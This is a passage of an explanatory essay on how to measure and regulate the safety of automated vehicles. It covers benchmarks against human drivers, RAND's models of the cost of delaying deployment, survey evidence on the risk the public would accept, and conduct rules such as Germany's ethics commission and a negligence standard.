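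Goodall (2023) estimated that early users of a driver-assistance feature had a crash rate 11 per cent higher with the feature on than with it off. If older cars cause 1.00 deaths per 100 million miles and cars with automatic braking cause 0.81, adding 11 per cent to the lower rate for the computer driver gives 0.90. The company can truthfully claim a 10 per cent improvement over older cars, although a person driving the same car would have caused fewer deaths.

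A better benchmark, the same car with the automation off, reveals this harm, which weights and group limits can't. For a robotaxi without a steering wheel, the nearest equivalent is a new human-driven car with the same brakes. The comparison with older cars is still useful for estimating the effect of replacing an old car with the automated one, which lowers the expected number of deaths from 1.00 to 0.90.

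Koopman raises a similar problem with passengers who would otherwise take public transport. In Goodall's figures, car occupants die at a rate of 0.28 per 100 million passenger-miles, and bus occupants at 0.015. A robotaxi 80 per cent safer than a car would still be nearly four times as dangerous for its passengers as a bus. If cheap robotaxis draw people off buses or lead them to travel more, total deaths can rise while the rate per mile falls. Koopman therefore prefers to measure deaths per head of population rather than per mile, which is still a count of expected deaths but includes the effect of changes in how people travel and how far.

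### The cost of waiting

Each extra requirement may delay the technology, and a delay can lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy that allows automated cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long term, waiting saved no more lives under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

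RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

| | Sales begin in 2020 | Sales begin in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At launch |
| Share of US miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

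Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) explains that the user, not the model, sets how fast people will buy automated cars and how fast those cars will improve. The results also depend on the user's assumptions about growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars and whether companies can upgrade cars already on the road.

In a rough version of the calculation, nearly all of the benefit comes from having very safe cars in wide use decades earlier. If 40,000 people a year would die without automated cars, and adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, sales starting in 2020 save about 840,000 lives by 2070. Sales starting in 2040 save about 430,000, and the ratio between the two totals is close to RAND's. The cars save only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives before 2035, while they are still improving.

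The crucial assumption is therefore that cars must be in wide use before they can become very safe. If companies could make them 90 per cent safer by 2025 with small test fleets, and buyers then took 30 years instead of 40 to adopt them, waiting until 2025 and selling from 2020 would each save about 860,000 lives. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that rapid improvement without widespread deployment would prevent most of the extra deaths from waiting, but they consider such improvement implausible.

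Waymo's record now makes it look less implausible that a company could develop safe self-driving cars on a test track. The company calculates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they drive 4 million miles a week, less than 0.01 per cent of US driving. But those miles were on public roads in only a few cities, so they don't show that a company could have learned as much on a test track.

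The permissive policy also requires a way to tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with that advantage would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it from deaths alone. Kalra admits that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

An error at launch might not matter much if the cars improve. In the rough model, cars that began 10 per cent *worse* than human drivers but were 90 per cent safer by 2035 would still save about 51,000 lives by then. If they never improved, they would cause about 96,000 extra deaths by 2070. Koopman and Widen object to accepting higher risk now for later benefits, because it transfers risk from future road users to present ones, and the benefits may never arrive. Their objection is to cars that start out worse than people, so it doesn't apply to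 Kalra and Groves's policy if the cars really are 10 per cent safer from the first day.

Others have used the result to argue for light regulation. Huddleston and Skorup (2019), in *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles*, cited it to the US Congress along with an estimate from the Mercatus Center, where they worked, that a 10 per cent delay would cost about 34,000 lives over 30 years. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro at the time, and says that this had no influence on the report.)

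Many of Koopman and Widen's extra requirements need not delay anything for long, so these calculations don't show that the requirements would cause too many deaths. In the rough model, postponing the whole technology by a month leads to about 2,400 more deaths by 2070, but a rule that makes one company fix how its cars behave near school buses would delay only a small part of it. Kalra herself thinks the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome.

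### What people say they would accept

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu produced the best-known figures for public tolerance by surveying 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Society for Risk Analysis' *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* (2018) describes the survey, which used a convenience sample rather than a random one. Half the respondents answered about human-driven cars and half about self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of death rates, such as one death per so many kilometres, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

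Comparing the two halves, the researchers concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, or caused 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. They proposed that people would broadly accept the risk if it were a hundredth of that on present roads, similar to the risk on trains and airliners.

Much of that hundredfold demand applies to human drivers too. Goodall converted the answers into miles and found that half of the respondents would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers and 0.028 from automated ones. The actual US rate in 2018 was 1.13. Respondents therefore wanted automated cars to be about 40 times safer than US traffic in 2018, but they also wanted human drivers to be nearly six times safer, so the extra demand on machines was a factor of about seven.

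Goodall also found that the survey's instructions gave US road death rates that were about a quarter of the real ones. People who think the roads are safer than they are will probably ask for lower death rates. Nobody asked the respondents whether their answers would change if waiting for safer cars led to more deaths, or if the remaining victims were mostly children.

A survey by Michael Nees, which Goodall reviews, asked 504 people how an automated car should rank among human drivers, instead of asking about tiny death rates. The median participant claimed to drive more safely than 74 per cent of people and wanted the car to rank about nine percentage points higher. Most wanted a car between the 95th and 99th percentiles. Such a ranking is hard to turn into a standard because many drivers never crash, and a car that had to match the safest 1 per cent might not be allowed a single crash.

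More recent polling measures fear instead of acceptable risk. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which a majority of respondents were afraid of self-driving technology. A company can use such a poll to anticipate a backlash, but a regulator can't derive a target death rate from it. If a regulator adopted the Tianjin survey's 75 per cent threshold, it would be choosing one of the policies that led to more deaths in Kalra and Groves's model.

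### Rules about conduct

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, set rules for both total harm and the car's conduct. As Koopman and Widen summarise them, rule 2 allows a system to be licensed only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and rule 3 treats the remaining risks as acceptable. When a crash is unavoidable, rule 9 forbids offsetting one victim against another or sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger. But the commission conceded that reducing the number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justifiable.

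A system that only minimises expected deaths would break rule 9. Suppose a car is about to hit a tree and each of its three passengers has a 40 per cent chance of dying, which is 1.2 expected deaths. If it swerves, the passengers will be safe but it will hit a pedestrian who has a 90 per cent chance of dying. The system would swerve, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.2. Counting the pedestrian's death one and a half times would prevent this with three passengers, but not with four.

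Koopman and Widen suggest a rule for such cases. Once the software predicts that the vehicle is likely to harm someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not hit anyone who wasn't already in danger. A planner can apply this by deleting the forbidden paths before it compares the others. But the rule depends on the software's predictions. If a 1 per cent chance of injury is enough to count as "already in danger", the rule would let the planner hit almost anyone nearby to reduce the total harm.

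Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also combines a standard for driving with a goal for overall road safety. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The government called for evidence in June 2025 on what the principles should contain. Until the principles are specific, a company can't know how its cars will be tested against the careful and competent driver.

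Careful and competent drivers didn't cause most of the more than 40,000 American deaths from human driving in 2023, which Changing Lanes cites as an objection to the standard. Goodall estimates from SHRP2, a study that recorded volunteers' driving, that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver crashes 33 per cent less often than average. Nearly all of that reduction comes from attention. Sobriety alone lowers the crash rate by only 0.5 per cent, although drunk driving is involved in a much larger share of fatal crashes. The SHRP2 figures include many trivial bumps, so they probably understate how many fewer deaths a careful driver causes.

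Widen and Koopman would apply a similar standard to each crash separately. A court would ask whether an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If so, the manufacturer would be liable, however safe the fleet was on average. Courts already treat people this way, as Koopman and Widen note: saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a person from one homicide.

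The negligence test has a practical advantage over statistics, because a single crash can show that a car drove negligently. The test need not cost companies much, though it may seem to punish those that save lives, since they pay for the deaths they cause through negligence and get nothing for the deaths they prevent. Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles, over which human drivers would have killed 111 people, and kills 20, ten of them through negligence. If the company pays $10 million for each of those ten deaths, the cost is one cent a mile.

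Of the objections, the stop-sign case is the strongest argument for a separate rule. A pass mark of "safer than human drivers" gives a company no reason to fix the fault once its cars meet that standard. An objective that minimises deaths favours the fix, but only if its estimates are right. A planner that fails to detect a cyclist without lights might calculate that running a red light on an apparently empty road at 3 a.m. is harmless. A rule to stop at red lights protects the cyclist even when the estimate is wrong, and lets other people rely on the car to stop. Koopman and Widen add that companies that find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it instead of ignoring it.

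Rules about conduct can't replace the death total, though. US regulators order recalls for specific defects, and Koopman notes that even the most dangerous model on the road counts as safe enough if nobody can identify a pattern in its crashes. He imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old, missing subtle warnings and relying on quick reactions. An inspector might find no defect to recall, and a court might find no negligence in most of the crashes, but more people would die than before.
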